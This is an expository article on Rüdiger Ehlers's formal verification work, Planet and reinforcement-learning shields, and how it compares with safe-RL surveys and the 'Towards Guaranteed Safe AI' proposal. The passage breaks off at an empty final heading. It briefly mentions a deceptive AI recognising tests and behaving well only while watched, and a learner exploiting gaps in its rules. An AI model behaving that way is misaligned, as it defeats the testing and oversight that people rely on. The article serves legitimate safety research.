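# Rüdiger Ehlers's work on formal guarantees and its place in AI safety

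## What Ehlers's methods guarantee

Rüdiger Ehlers is a German computer scientist who works on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. Two papers from 2017 connect his work to AI safety. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, he presented Planet, an early tool for proving properties of trained neural networks. With Alshiekh, Bloem and three others, he also wrote *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which brought shields into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A shield is a component, computed in advance, that removes or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs.

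Ehlers's 2013 doctoral thesis at Saarland University, *Symmetric and Efficient Synthesis*, is about reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a description of how it should behave. Shields come from this field. He led a junior research group at the University of Bremen from 2014 to 2019, according to his staff page at Clausthal University of Technology (TU Clausthal), *Prof. Dr. Rüdiger Ehlers*. Both 2017 papers, from this period, also list the research centre DFKI as his affiliation. Since 2019 he has been Professor of Embedded Systems at TU Clausthal. The university's *Teaching Prize 2025 awarded to Prof. Rüdiger Ehlers* (2025) lists the validation of systems that use AI among his research topics, along with reactive synthesis and provably hard computational problems.

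Ehlers appears to have made no public statement about AI risk or alignment. The nearest thing is *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), a technical survey he co-wrote with Könighofer, Bloem and others about components that enforce correct behaviour on self-learning agents at runtime.

### A guarantee is a conditional

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, given stated assumptions about its environment. The specification is a precise statement, in logic or inequalities, of what the system may and may not do. Written out in full, a guarantee has the form of an if-then sentence:

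*If the specification expresses what people actually want, if the environment model covers everything that can happen, and if the check is sound and finishes, then the system is safe.*

An environment model is a mathematical description of how the surroundings can respond to the system's actions. A check is sound if it never passes a system that violates the specification. Mathematicians can prove soundness once and for all. Whether a check finishes in reasonable time depends on the size of the problem. The conditions on the specification and the model, however, relate formulas to the world, so no proof inside the formalism can establish them.

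Ehlers is one of fifteen authors of *Formalizing and Guaranteeing\* Human-Robot Interaction*, by Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), whose title marks the word "Guaranteeing" with an asterisk. They write that specifications can never cover the full behaviour of a physical system, so a guarantee is always relative to a specification. They also describe assume-guarantee reasoning, in which engineers verify a system only for inputs that satisfy a stated assumption. If an input breaks the assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. Kress-Gazit and colleagues count this as a benefit as well as a limit, because designers who have to write down their assumptions can see where the guarantee stops and plan for what happens beyond it.

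### Proofs about networks and proofs about actions

Planet and shields both deliver conditionals of this form, but about different things.

Ehlers defines neural network verification for a fixed network that computes a function *f* from *n* input numbers to *m* output numbers. The user supplies a set of linear constraints on those inputs and outputs. The task is to find an input that, together with its output, satisfies all the constraints, or to prove that none exists. To get a guarantee, the user writes constraints that describe the bad case. Suppose a network in a car scores a camera picture for "obstacle" and for "clear road". The constraints could require every pixel to be within a small range of its value in a reference picture of an obstacle, and the "clear road" score to be at least as high as the "obstacle" score. If no solution exists, the network scores "obstacle" higher for every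 picture within that range, including untested ones. Any solution is a specific picture that the network gets wrong.

Planet does this search by combining a logic solver with linear programming. The result holds for one set of weights, so it no longer applies once the network is retrained. It also covers only the network's output. Whether the car stops in time after the network correctly outputs "obstacle" depends on brakes, speed and road surface, which are not part of the verification problem.

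A shield restricts the actions that reach the environment without examining the network. The proof covers whole sequences of actions and their consequences, so the engineer needs a model of how the environment responds. Network verification does not need such a model; its assumptions about the world are in the chosen range of inputs. A shield's proof depends on the learner's inputs and outputs, so it applies to almost any learner and remains valid after retraining. It also holds during training, when the agent behaves worst.

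### How to build a shield

The idea had two forerunners, both from 2015. Bloem, Könighofer, Könighofer and Wang proposed synthesising a shield and attaching it to a finished system to enforce safety properties at runtime. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu started from a controller that was correct by construction but left several choices open, and used reinforcement learning to pick the best-performing ones. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the second method does not work with function approximation, which lets a learner, typically using a neural network, generalise over more situations than it could list in a table.

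The construction starts from a safety property, which specifies that something bad never happens. Every sequence of events that violates such a property does so after finitely many steps, and nothing later can repair the violation. "The robot eventually reaches the goal" is not a safety property, because a robot that has not yet arrived might still do so. A shield does not enforce aims of that kind and leaves them to the reward. Engineers write the property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step"). A known procedure turns the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action per step and enters an error state as soon as the sequence violates the property.

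A second automaton serves as the environment model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. The real environment is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a next state with some probability and each move brings a reward. The abstraction drops the probabilities and rewards. It uses coarse labels for the states, such as "level between 3 and 4 litres", and records only which labels can follow which under each action. It must permit every sequence that the real environment can produce, but it may also permit others. A finite abstraction can meet this requirement even if the real environment has infinitely many states or the engineers know it only approximately.

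The two automata together define a game. Each position pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment player picks an observation and the system player picks an action. The system player loses if the game reaches a position where the specification is violated and the environment has kept to the abstraction. If the environment departs from the abstraction first, the system player wins automatically, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction.

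Next, an algorithm computes the winning region, the set of positions from which the system player can avoid ever losing. The standard method works backwards. It starts with all positions that are not yet lost and removes each one where some observation leaves the system player without an action that stays inside the set. Removing positions may leave others without such an action, so the algorithm repeats the pass until nothing changes. This repetition makes the system plan ahead. In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the algorithm removes the positions where braking would come too late, even though nothing has gone wrong in them yet.

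The shield then follows the game position as the agent acts, and at each step counts an action as safe if it leads to a position in the winning region. Engineers can place it at either end of the learner:

- **Before the learner** ("preemptive" shielding). The shield hands over the list of safe actions and the learner picks from it.
- **After the learner** ("post-posed" shielding). The learner picks freely, and the shield passes the action on if it is safe and substitutes a safe one if it is not. The learner may also submit a ranking, in which case the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action.

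A shield placed after the learner also works for an agent that no longer learns. During training, the designer has to choose what reward to assign to an action that the shield overruled. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the substitute action earned. With the penalty, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, and with the substitute's reward, the agent has no reason to avoid them. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because shielding makes the agent and shield safe together, while the agent alone may be as unsafe as before.

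### The hot-water tank

The paper's running example, which is small enough to check by hand, is a tank that holds up to 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second only while a valve is open. To limit wear, the controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand, so the controller has to learn which levels use little energy.

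In temporal logic, the rule for closing the valve is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)). This means that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that. A similar formula with open and closed swapped covers opening, and two more require the level to stay above 0 and below 100. The automaton for the whole specification tracks the level only through the labels "below 1", "1 to 99" and "above 99", so the range it allows is a litre narrower at each end.

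Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres a second come in and nothing goes out, which would raise the level from 93 litres to 99. The shield therefore blocks opening above 93. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres may drain away and lower the level from 4 litres to 1. Below 4 litres, the shield therefore keeps an open valve open. The diagrams in Alshiekh and colleagues show what could happen if the controller closed the valve at 3 litres. The level could fall to 2, then to 1, and then below 1 before the controller may open the valve again. People might draw no water in those seconds, but the shield still blocks closing because the failure is possible in the model.

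The limits depend on the valve's history as well as on the level. At 95 litres, the shield blocks opening a closed valve, but a valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open for another second, because the level can then reach at most 97 and the controller is free to close the valve. The specification automaton therefore needs six states: closed and free to open, one second into opening, two seconds into opening, open and free to close, one second into closing, and two seconds into closing. The abstraction has 100 states, one per litre. The game has 6 × 100 = 600 positions, plus one error state for all broken rules and one "paradise" state for all departures from the model, for a total of 602.

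The shield's guarantee depends on the model being accurate. In the model, an open valve brings in at least 1 litre a second and at most 1 litre a second leaves, so opening the valve always stops the level from falling. If the mains pressure drops and the inflow is only half a litre a second, the level can fall with the valve open, and no controller could guarantee that the tank won't run dry. The shield gives no protection in this case. Once the level falls while the valve is open, the game used to construct the shield enters the paradise state, from which every action counts as winning, so the shield blocks nothing from then on.

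### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is correct. The argument is short. Play starts inside the winning region, the shield only lets through actions that stay inside it, and by the definition of the region there is always at least one such action, so the agent never gets stuck. The specification can then fail only after the environment has left the abstraction. (If the starting position is not winning, no shield exists for that specification and model, and the computation reveals this before anyone deploys anything.)

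They also prove minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only when it must. If the shield blocks an action, the environment player could answer that action by forcing a violation using only moves that the abstraction permits. Because the property is a safety property, the violation would come after finitely many steps. An environment in which every permitted move has some positive probability would fit the model and everything observed so far. In that environment, the blocked action would lead to a violation with positive probability whatever the learner did afterwards. A shield that has to be correct in every environment fitting the model must therefore block that action.

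"Minimal" is therefore relative to the model. A cruder abstraction permits more bad cases, so the shield blocks more. The abstraction also contains no probabilities, so the shield treats a one-in-a-billion event the same as a likely one. Researchers are still working on alternatives to this all-or-nothing standard, for instance in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

The environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state. A learning algorithm that provably converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this combined one, and it finds the best behaviour available under the shield. This guarantee generally requires the learner to see the shield's state as well as the environment's, because whether an action is available may depend on history, as with the valve.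 It also requires a shield placed after the learner to follow a fixed rule when it has to choose a substitute action itself, since otherwise the combined process would change during learning. Many deep learning methods have no convergence proof, and shielding does not give them one. However, safety does not depend on convergence, and the correctness proof covers even a learner that never improves.

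### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields in four settings on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The times they report for computing a shield are all about 2 seconds or less.

In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order. On a 9-by-9 grid it had to avoid walls and never stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and the shield took 2 seconds to compute. On a 15-by-9 grid it had to avoid walls and a moving opponent, and the shield took 0.6 seconds. Only unshielded learners ran into negative rewards. On the smaller grid, a learner given a large penalty for unsafe actions instead of a shield failed to reach the reward that the others reached. On the larger grid, only the shielded learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for overruled ones found the optimal path; the other shielded variants settled on worse paths.

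In the driving task, a small neural network had to learn to steer a simulated car clockwise around a block without hitting a wall, choosing among eight headings. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall closer than 60 pixels. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster.

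The third setting was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield made the submarine surface in time and prevented it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. The shielded learner followed both rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one. The learner used only screen images, but the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator's internal state. Outside a simulator, those readings would have to come from reliable sensors.

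The computation took less than a second for the water tank. The researchers ran two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, each with and without a shield placed after the learner. All four combinations reached an optimal policy, and the shielded ones reached it considerably sooner.

The absence of violations in these runs is weak evidence for the method, since the proof already rules violations out wherever the model is right, and in the grid worlds the model was an exact copy of the environment. The results on learning are more informative, because no theorem predicts them and a safety component could have hurt performance. In these tasks the shield did not reduce performance and mostly improved it, plausibly because the learner wasted less time on disasters and, in the grid worlds, could update several actions at once whenever the shield overruled it. The tasks are tiny, though,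 and the researchers could write the rules for each in a few lines.

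## How safe reinforcement learning surveys and "guaranteed safe AI" treat this work

In 2015, two years before the shielding paper, García and Fernández published the first survey to sort safe reinforcement learning into categories. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, the survey separated methods that change what the agent optimizes from methods that change how it explores. A shield belongs in the second group because it limits which actions the learner can try without changing the reward. The fit is loose, though, because a shield stays on after exploration has ended, and a designer who penalizes overruled actions also changes the reward.

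### Hard guarantees and three ways to intervene

Krasowski and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning methods by the strength of their guarantees. Most methods guarantee nothing. The designer writes safety into the reward or adds a separate constraint, and the agent learns from its own accidents. These methods need no model of the environment, which makes them attractive where accidents do little harm. Other methods use probabilistic models and occasionally allow an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees that hold during both training and operation. Their search found 620 papers, of which 47 met that standard, and they describe the one by Alshiekh and colleagues as among the earliest. They exclude work that only verifies a policy after training, so their survey does not cover Planet's verification of finished networks.

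Within the 47 papers, they distinguish three ways of dealing with an unsafe action. Suppose an agent can steer between −30 and 30 degrees, only angles between −20 and 20 are provably safe, and the agent wants 30:

- Action replacement substitutes some safe angle, which it either draws at random or takes from a failsafe controller.
- Action projection picks the closest safe angle, which is 20.
- Action masking lets the agent choose only among safe angles in the first place. The version that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions squeezes the whole range into the safe one. A choice of 30 becomes 20, but a choice of 15, which was already safe, becomes 10.

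They list the shielding paper under replacement. That category fits a shield placed after the learner, but the paper also describes a shield placed before it, which works as a mask, so the paper covers two of the three categories. It has no version of projection, which requires a measure of distance between actions and so can't find the closest safe setting for a valve that is either open or closed.

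Krasowski and colleagues write that the method of Alshiekh and colleagues suits only small, discrete state spaces. They say that the computation needed to build the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states, and that the computation needed to check actions grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Their overview of applications lists the Alshiekh paper under grid-world games, whereas many of the later papers deal with drones, cars or power systems.

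They also ran a benchmark on two standard control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. All the provably safe methods remained safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, although it is comparatively simple to build. This may be because random replacement spreads the agent's actions over the whole safe range, while projection concentrates them at its edge.

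Adding a penalty whenever the safety mechanism stepped in improved performance further. Alshiekh and colleagues saw the opposite on their larger grid, where the only learner to find the optimal path received no penalty. Both studies tested few tasks, and the best reward scheme probably depends on the task and the algorithm. The benchmark used no temporal logic. Instead, Krasowski and colleagues computed a set of states in which the system can always remain, which plays the same role as a shield's winning region. Their results therefore support replacement as a way of intervening, but do not show how well the 2017 construction would do on such tasks.

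### The 2025 review of shielding

Könighofer and Bloem, two of Ehlers's co-authors on the shielding paper, later reviewed the method with three colleagues in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides safe reinforcement learning into shaping the reward, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime.

The review traces shields for reinforcement learning to a 2017 journal article, *Shield Synthesis*, by Könighofer, Alshiekh, Bloem and four others, none of them Ehlers. Its reference list omits the 2018 AAAI paper that he co-wrote, and so understates his part in the field. It does include a 2021 paper that he co-wrote on shielding several agents at once, cited for the result that learning algorithms still converge under a shield. The omission looks more like a slip than a judgement, because the review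 dates the first works on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018 and its acknowledgements thank Ehlers for "his great contributions to shields for reinforcement learning".

Könighofer and colleagues name three drawbacks of shielding. First, a shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. A shield can keep the system out of a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Second, a shield can slow learning down, because visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent to generalize. Third, a shield can require a lot of computation. Könighofer and colleagues put the time for solving the game as linear in the size of the game graph, which differs from the account of Krasowski and colleagues. In practice the two accounts lead to a similar conclusion, because the graph for a realistic environment can be enormous.

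Much of the review covers shields that tolerate some risk, which the 2017 construction does not allow. In one demonstration, a drone delivers a package between buildings, and in each cell of the grid the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The reviewers computed shields that look 20 steps ahead and accept an accident probability of 0, 3 or 5%. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with either risk-tolerant shield than with no shield or with the zero-risk shield, which sent it on a long detour around a building.

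However, such a shield does not guarantee that the accident probability stays below the threshold. It allows an action if the agent *could* still keep the probability below the threshold by acting as cautiously as possible afterwards, but it does not force the agent to do so. In an example from the review, the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%, and an agent stays within that limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The shield permits the risky action at every step, so a shielded agent can exceed the limit. Stricter methods track the risks already taken, but the reviewers describe them as conservative and hard to compute.

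In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2026) still call shielding a prominent technique, though Pranger and co-author Könighofer helped to develop it. They add that guarantees are not enough for people to trust a learned system, because people also need to understand its behaviour.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They arrive at formal guarantees from a different concern, that AI systems may become more capable than people. They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for such systems, because testers can miss a serious failure and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

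"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. The definition also requires that the specification express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model cover every future effect relevant to safety. "Safety" here means any important requirement on behaviour, which is broader than its meaning in formal methods, where a safety property requires that something bad never happens.

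An appendix gives the definition in symbols. A policy π turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each combination of policy and world model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

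A shield fits this scheme well. Its abstraction can serve as *m* if *m* assigns to each state and action the set of all distributions over the labels that the abstraction permits next. Then ψ(π, *m*) can be the lowest probability, over all environments that fit the model, that the rules hold forever. The correctness proof shows that this probability is 1 for the agent and shield together.

### Where shields and Planet fall on the scales

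Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They don't place shields or Planet on these scales, so the placements below are inferences from their definitions.

World models run from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 there is no world model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models, and at Level 4 the models are formally verified to be sound abstractions of physical laws. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

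Engineers write a shield's abstraction by hand and can inspect all of it, which suggests Level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues rate hand-made models higher, at Level 4 or 5. By their definition, though, the water tank's model would reach Level 4 only if someone proved its limits on inflow and outflow from the physics of the pipes.

Planet has no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, people can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, although they often want to know how outcomes relate to inputs. A result from Planet holds in every possible world, as Level 5 requires, but only because it covers the network's scores and not what the car then does, so it belongs at Level 0 as evidence about the car's safety.

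The levels for specifications run from Level 0, which has no specification, to Level 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in all contexts. Level 1 uses human judges who follow their intuitions, Level 2 uses rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, and Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties. Level 4 uses logical formulas that rely on neural networks to recognize human concepts, Level 5 uses specifications that AI assembles from parts that people have audited, and Level 6 uses hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties. Both of Ehlers's methods are at Level 3.

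The verifier scale runs from Level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated attacks that exploit the system's internal states. Procedures at Levels 6 and 7 would cover every possible input if they ran forever, and those at Level 8 also measure, after a finite time, how much they have not yet covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability is zero counts. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want Level 8 or higher. A 2017-style shield reaches Level 9, and so does Planet whenever its search finishes without finding a violation. For a risk-tolerant shield to reach Level 9, someone would have to bound the failure probability of the agent and shield together, because the agent can exceed the shield's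 threshold.

Both methods already rank near the top for proof but much lower for specifications, and Planet also lacks a world model.

### Kinship without visible influence

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in its third version from July 2024, cites neither the Planet paper nor the shielding paper, nor the 2015 forerunner by Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, so the close fit does not show that Ehlers's papers shaped the proposal. For neural network verification, Planet's field, it cites overviews by Seshia and colleagues (2022) and Albarghouthi (2021). Among algorithms designed to come with guarantees, it cites a 2016 paper on safety-constrained reinforcement learning by Junges and colleagues, including Topcu, who also co-wrote the shielding paper. The only direct citation runs the other way, from Könighofer and colleagues, who cite the proposal for the remark that reinforcement learning provides no safety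 guarantees.

Some of the mechanisms are also similar. In the architecture that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a verifier must approve any output before it can affect the world, and they explicitly include runtime verification. A shield placed after the learner is a check of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup that can take over and bring the system to a safe state. For a self-driving car, the backup would have a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about the road.

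This monitor and its backup are meant for when the environment departs from the abstraction. The monitor resembles a shield, but the 2017 shield stops blocking anything at that point. Könighofer and colleagues similarly recommend that systems with risk-tolerant shields have a fallback, such as braking or landing, in case they end up outside the winning region.

People concerned about AI risk had noticed shielding before the 2024 proposal. The first interview on Quinn Dougherty's *Technical AI Safety Podcast*, in January 2021, was with Könighofer and Ehlers about the shielding paper. Dougherty started the podcast because he thought artificial general intelligence might threaten the future of sentient life. But he said episodes would focus on technical work and not discuss why AI safety matters, so the invitation is evidence of his interest in shielding, not of his guests' views on AI risk.

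### Different ambitions

Dalrymple and colleagues count several research agendas as central examples of guaranteed safe AI. One is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set out in early 2024 at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Another is Bengio's "cautious scientist" proposal, which replaces the hand-made world model with a learned one. The proposal uses Bayesian inference, which weighs many theories by how well each accounts for the data. Calculating the weights exactly is usually intractable, so a large neural network learns to sample theories roughly in proportion to their weights, and further training should make it more accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues place the resulting model at Level 2 for world models, or Level 4 if it passes additional checks.

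A 2017-style shield gives equal weight to everything its hand-written model permits. Bengio's proposal weights each possibility according to the data, which suits environments that nobody can describe by hand, but its guarantee depends on how well the network has learned to approximate those weights.

The two bodies of work are also meant for different systems. Ehlers's papers deal with controllers and classifiers whose tasks someone can write down, such as keeping the water in a tank between two levels or telling an obstacle from a clear road. Dalrymple and colleagues want an approach that also works for systems more intelligent than people. Some of their examples are close to Ehlers's kind of problem, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Others are far from it, such as an AI agent that designs geoengineering measures to stabilize the climate without harming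 ecosystems. Dalrymple and colleagues state the specification for this agent in one English sentence, while the specification for the water tank takes four formulas in temporal logic.

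## Whether the specification and the environment model can be right

People can specify a water tank in four formulas because they know exactly what the tank must not do. They tend to use neural networks where they lack that knowledge. Ehlers begins the Planet paper with this problem, writing that many computing tasks are extremely hard to formalize, such as telling a handwritten 2 from a 7. Nobody has a formula that covers all common handwriting styles, so engineers train a network on labelled pictures. They would need such a formula to prove that the network reads every 2 correctly.

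Leucker (2020), in *Formal verification of neural networks?*, argues that machine learning is popular because no formal specification exists, which makes traditional verification the wrong tool. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, whereas validation checks whether it is the right system. Leucker writes that people typically demand validation of learned systems, and that they can get formal evidence for it only after someone formalizes the informal requirements. A faster prover would not help with that step.

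### Safety cases

Ehlers largely agrees. He calls it unrealistic to verify correct behaviour in all cases without a complete formal specification, and proposes checking "safety cases" instead. He uses the term more narrowly than safety engineers, who usually mean a documented argument that a system is safe. In his sense, the engineer describes a set of conditions under which the right output is clear, then checks that the network gives that output under all of them. For a self-driving car, the engineer could model what obstacles look like and require the network to detect every obstacle that fits the model. For handwriting recognition, the set could be all images close to an example image.

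Like any result from Planet, such a check covers every input in the chosen set and no others. Suppose an engineer takes one picture of a 7 and allows every pixel to change slightly. Moving the digit two pixels to the left turns some black pixels white and some white pixels black, so the new image is outside the set, although anyone would still read it as a 7. The engineer can add more examples, but cannot know when they cover every way people write a 7. The engineer must also judge how much change to allow. If the limit is too small, the proof covers little beyond the original picture, and if it is too large, the set includes images that nobody would call a 7.

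Ehlers claims only that such checks would help with certification and give engineers useful feedback. That claim is fair, but it does not refute Leucker's argument, because a collection of safety cases specifies only samples of the task.

### Rules that leave something out

A shield avoids part of this problem, since its designer only has to say what must never happen. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. The specification requires the car to keep to the correct lane, stop at red lights and obey the speed limit, while the learner picks up subtler things, such as the driver's preference for a smooth ride.

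A list of prohibitions can still be incomplete. The tank in their running example stores hot water, but its specification covers only the water level and the valve. Water at any temperature, even scalding, satisfies all four formulas. If the learner also controlled the heater, it could save energy by switching the heater off, and the shield would not prevent this. No proof would reveal the omission, because the proof starts from the formulas. An engineer who notices the gap can add a formula that keeps the temperature within limits. The shield then needs a temperature reading and a model of how fast the water heats and cools, so a longer specification usually requires a larger environment model.

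Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies to the specification objection. One, which they take from Seshia and colleagues, is to specify the whole system rather than its parts. Nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, but "the car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian" can be specified in terms of distances. This is probably the best of the replies for physical machines. However, the proof must then account for how often and in what circumstances the camera and network miss a pedestrian, which moves the difficulty into the environment model.

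Another reply is to use conservative properties, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, a specification could require that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it. This requirement would exclude many harms without listing them, but a system that strictly obeyed it would be of little use for most jobs, and somebody would still have to define "incentive" and "influence" formally.

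Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help write specifications. AI systems could propose drafts, criticize them, and generate cases that one draft allows and another forbids. Such cases seem especially useful, because people often find it easier to judge a concrete case than a formula. But comparing drafts this way misses anything they all omit. Two drafts of the tank specification that both leave out temperature, for example, would never differ over scalding water.

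The same authors also describe problems with learning the specification from human behaviour. Most kinds of data fit many different reward functions, even when the amount of data is unlimited, and the results depend heavily on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects what they want. The learned function is also typically impossible to interpret, so people can't audit it as they could a formula.

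Dalrymple and colleagues make their largest concessions about specifications that would have to cover harm in general. To require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, an engineer would need a very detailed model of the world, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and what happens next. The engineer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a black-box model. "Harm" is also vague, and people dispute its edge cases. Measurable stand-ins for harm run into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stand-in may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it when a capable system optimizes for it, so Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification for such a system may need to be highly accurate.

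They try to limit this pressure by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. A shield's yes-or-no rules can be satisfied completely. But the learner still maximizes a reward within those rules, and will use any gap in them that yields a higher reward.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do or optimize. This is true, but it only shows that those approaches share the problem. People can write a specification for a tank, a car's braking or a list of forbidden DNA sequences and correct it as they find gaps, but nobody has yet written one for harm in general that would support a proof.

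### Why a shield needs a model

Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for an environment model as the main downside of their method. They argue that it is unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, a shield cannot tell safe actions from unsafe ones without some information about that dependence. The argument is sound, but it does not show that the designer will have enough information. In the method's favour, the model can leave out everything irrelevant to the safety rules. The tank's model, for example, omits the heater's energy use, which is the hardest part of the system to describe.

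The guarantee no longer holds once the environment departs from the model, because such a departure counts as a win for the system in the game used to build the shield. Suppose the inflow is actually 3 litres a second, while the model allows at most 2. The shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres. If nobody draws water while the valve has to stay open, the level reaches 96 litres after one second and 99 after two, and the 100-litre tank overflows during the third.

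Because no rule can break before the environment has departed from the model, accurate readings can at least give a warning. The reading of 96 litres is impossible under the model, and it comes two seconds before the overflow. A backup controller of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, with a smaller specification, could close the valve at that moment. It would break the rule about valve wear but keep the water in the tank. The original shield only stops blocking actions, so the learner may close the valve but doesn't have to. The warning would come too late if a pipe burst and the tank emptied within a second, because the rule would break at the same moment as the environment departed from the model.

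The proof applies only if the readings give every real state the right label. The Seaquest shield took its readings from the simulator, so the experimenters assumed perfect perception. A real submarine with a faulty oxygen gauge could run out of air while every label looked normal, and nothing would show a departure from the model. If a neural network read the gauge from camera images, engineers would have to verify that network too, and they would again face the problem of specifying what it should see.

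### A highway that did not match its specification

A case study from 2025 is a rare test of how well a careful model fits an environment that the modellers did not design. The organizers of ABZ, a conference on formal methods, published a written specification for a self-driving car on a highway, together with a simulator and trained agents. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, modelled the single-lane version with differential equations for the cars' motion. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car whose controller obeys certain conditions never collides, however long the trip.

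Their model cautiously assumes that the other car may accelerate or brake at any rate within its limits, at any time. When following, the controlled car must keep enough distance to avoid a collision even if the front car brakes as hard as possible and the controlled car's brakes work only at their guaranteed minimum. A car that decelerates at *b* metres per second squared from speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, and the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared but the rear car is sure of only 5, they need 45 and 90 metres to stop, so the gap must exceed 45 metres. The controller also needs a margin for its reaction time.

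When Prebet and colleagues connected this model to the simulator, the two did not match. In the written specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the agents supplied with the study, it lowered a target speed by 5, and a second controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. The proof did not apply to those agents, so the researchers trained a new network whose actions matched the specification.

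Cars in the simulator rarely braked hard, so the new network had not learned to expect it. In 1,000 runs with a front car that made an emergency stop, the unprotected network crashed 996 times. With a shield derived from the proof, it never crashed. Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network on more emergency stops, and it got through 1,000 test runs without a crash. A verifier still found 11,059 regions of inputs where this network could act unsafely, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

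The shield's record of zero crashes is partly an experimental result, because the proof covers only the steps on which the simulator and the model agree. This type of shield normally acts only when the surroundings behave as modelled. The simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most situations, so the researchers relaxed it. In 221 of the simulations for the second network, the car crashed even when it made the emergency stop that should be safe according to the proof. The researchers traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps, and in their worked example the crash disappeared with finer steps.

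The study supports both sides of the argument. Because Prebet and colleagues had written their assumptions down, they could find errors that ordinary testing had missed. But their simulated world was a program with written documentation, and it still did not match the model. They treated the model as right and the simulator as wrong, and acknowledge that in reality the model can be the one that is wrong.

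### Better models and what they assume

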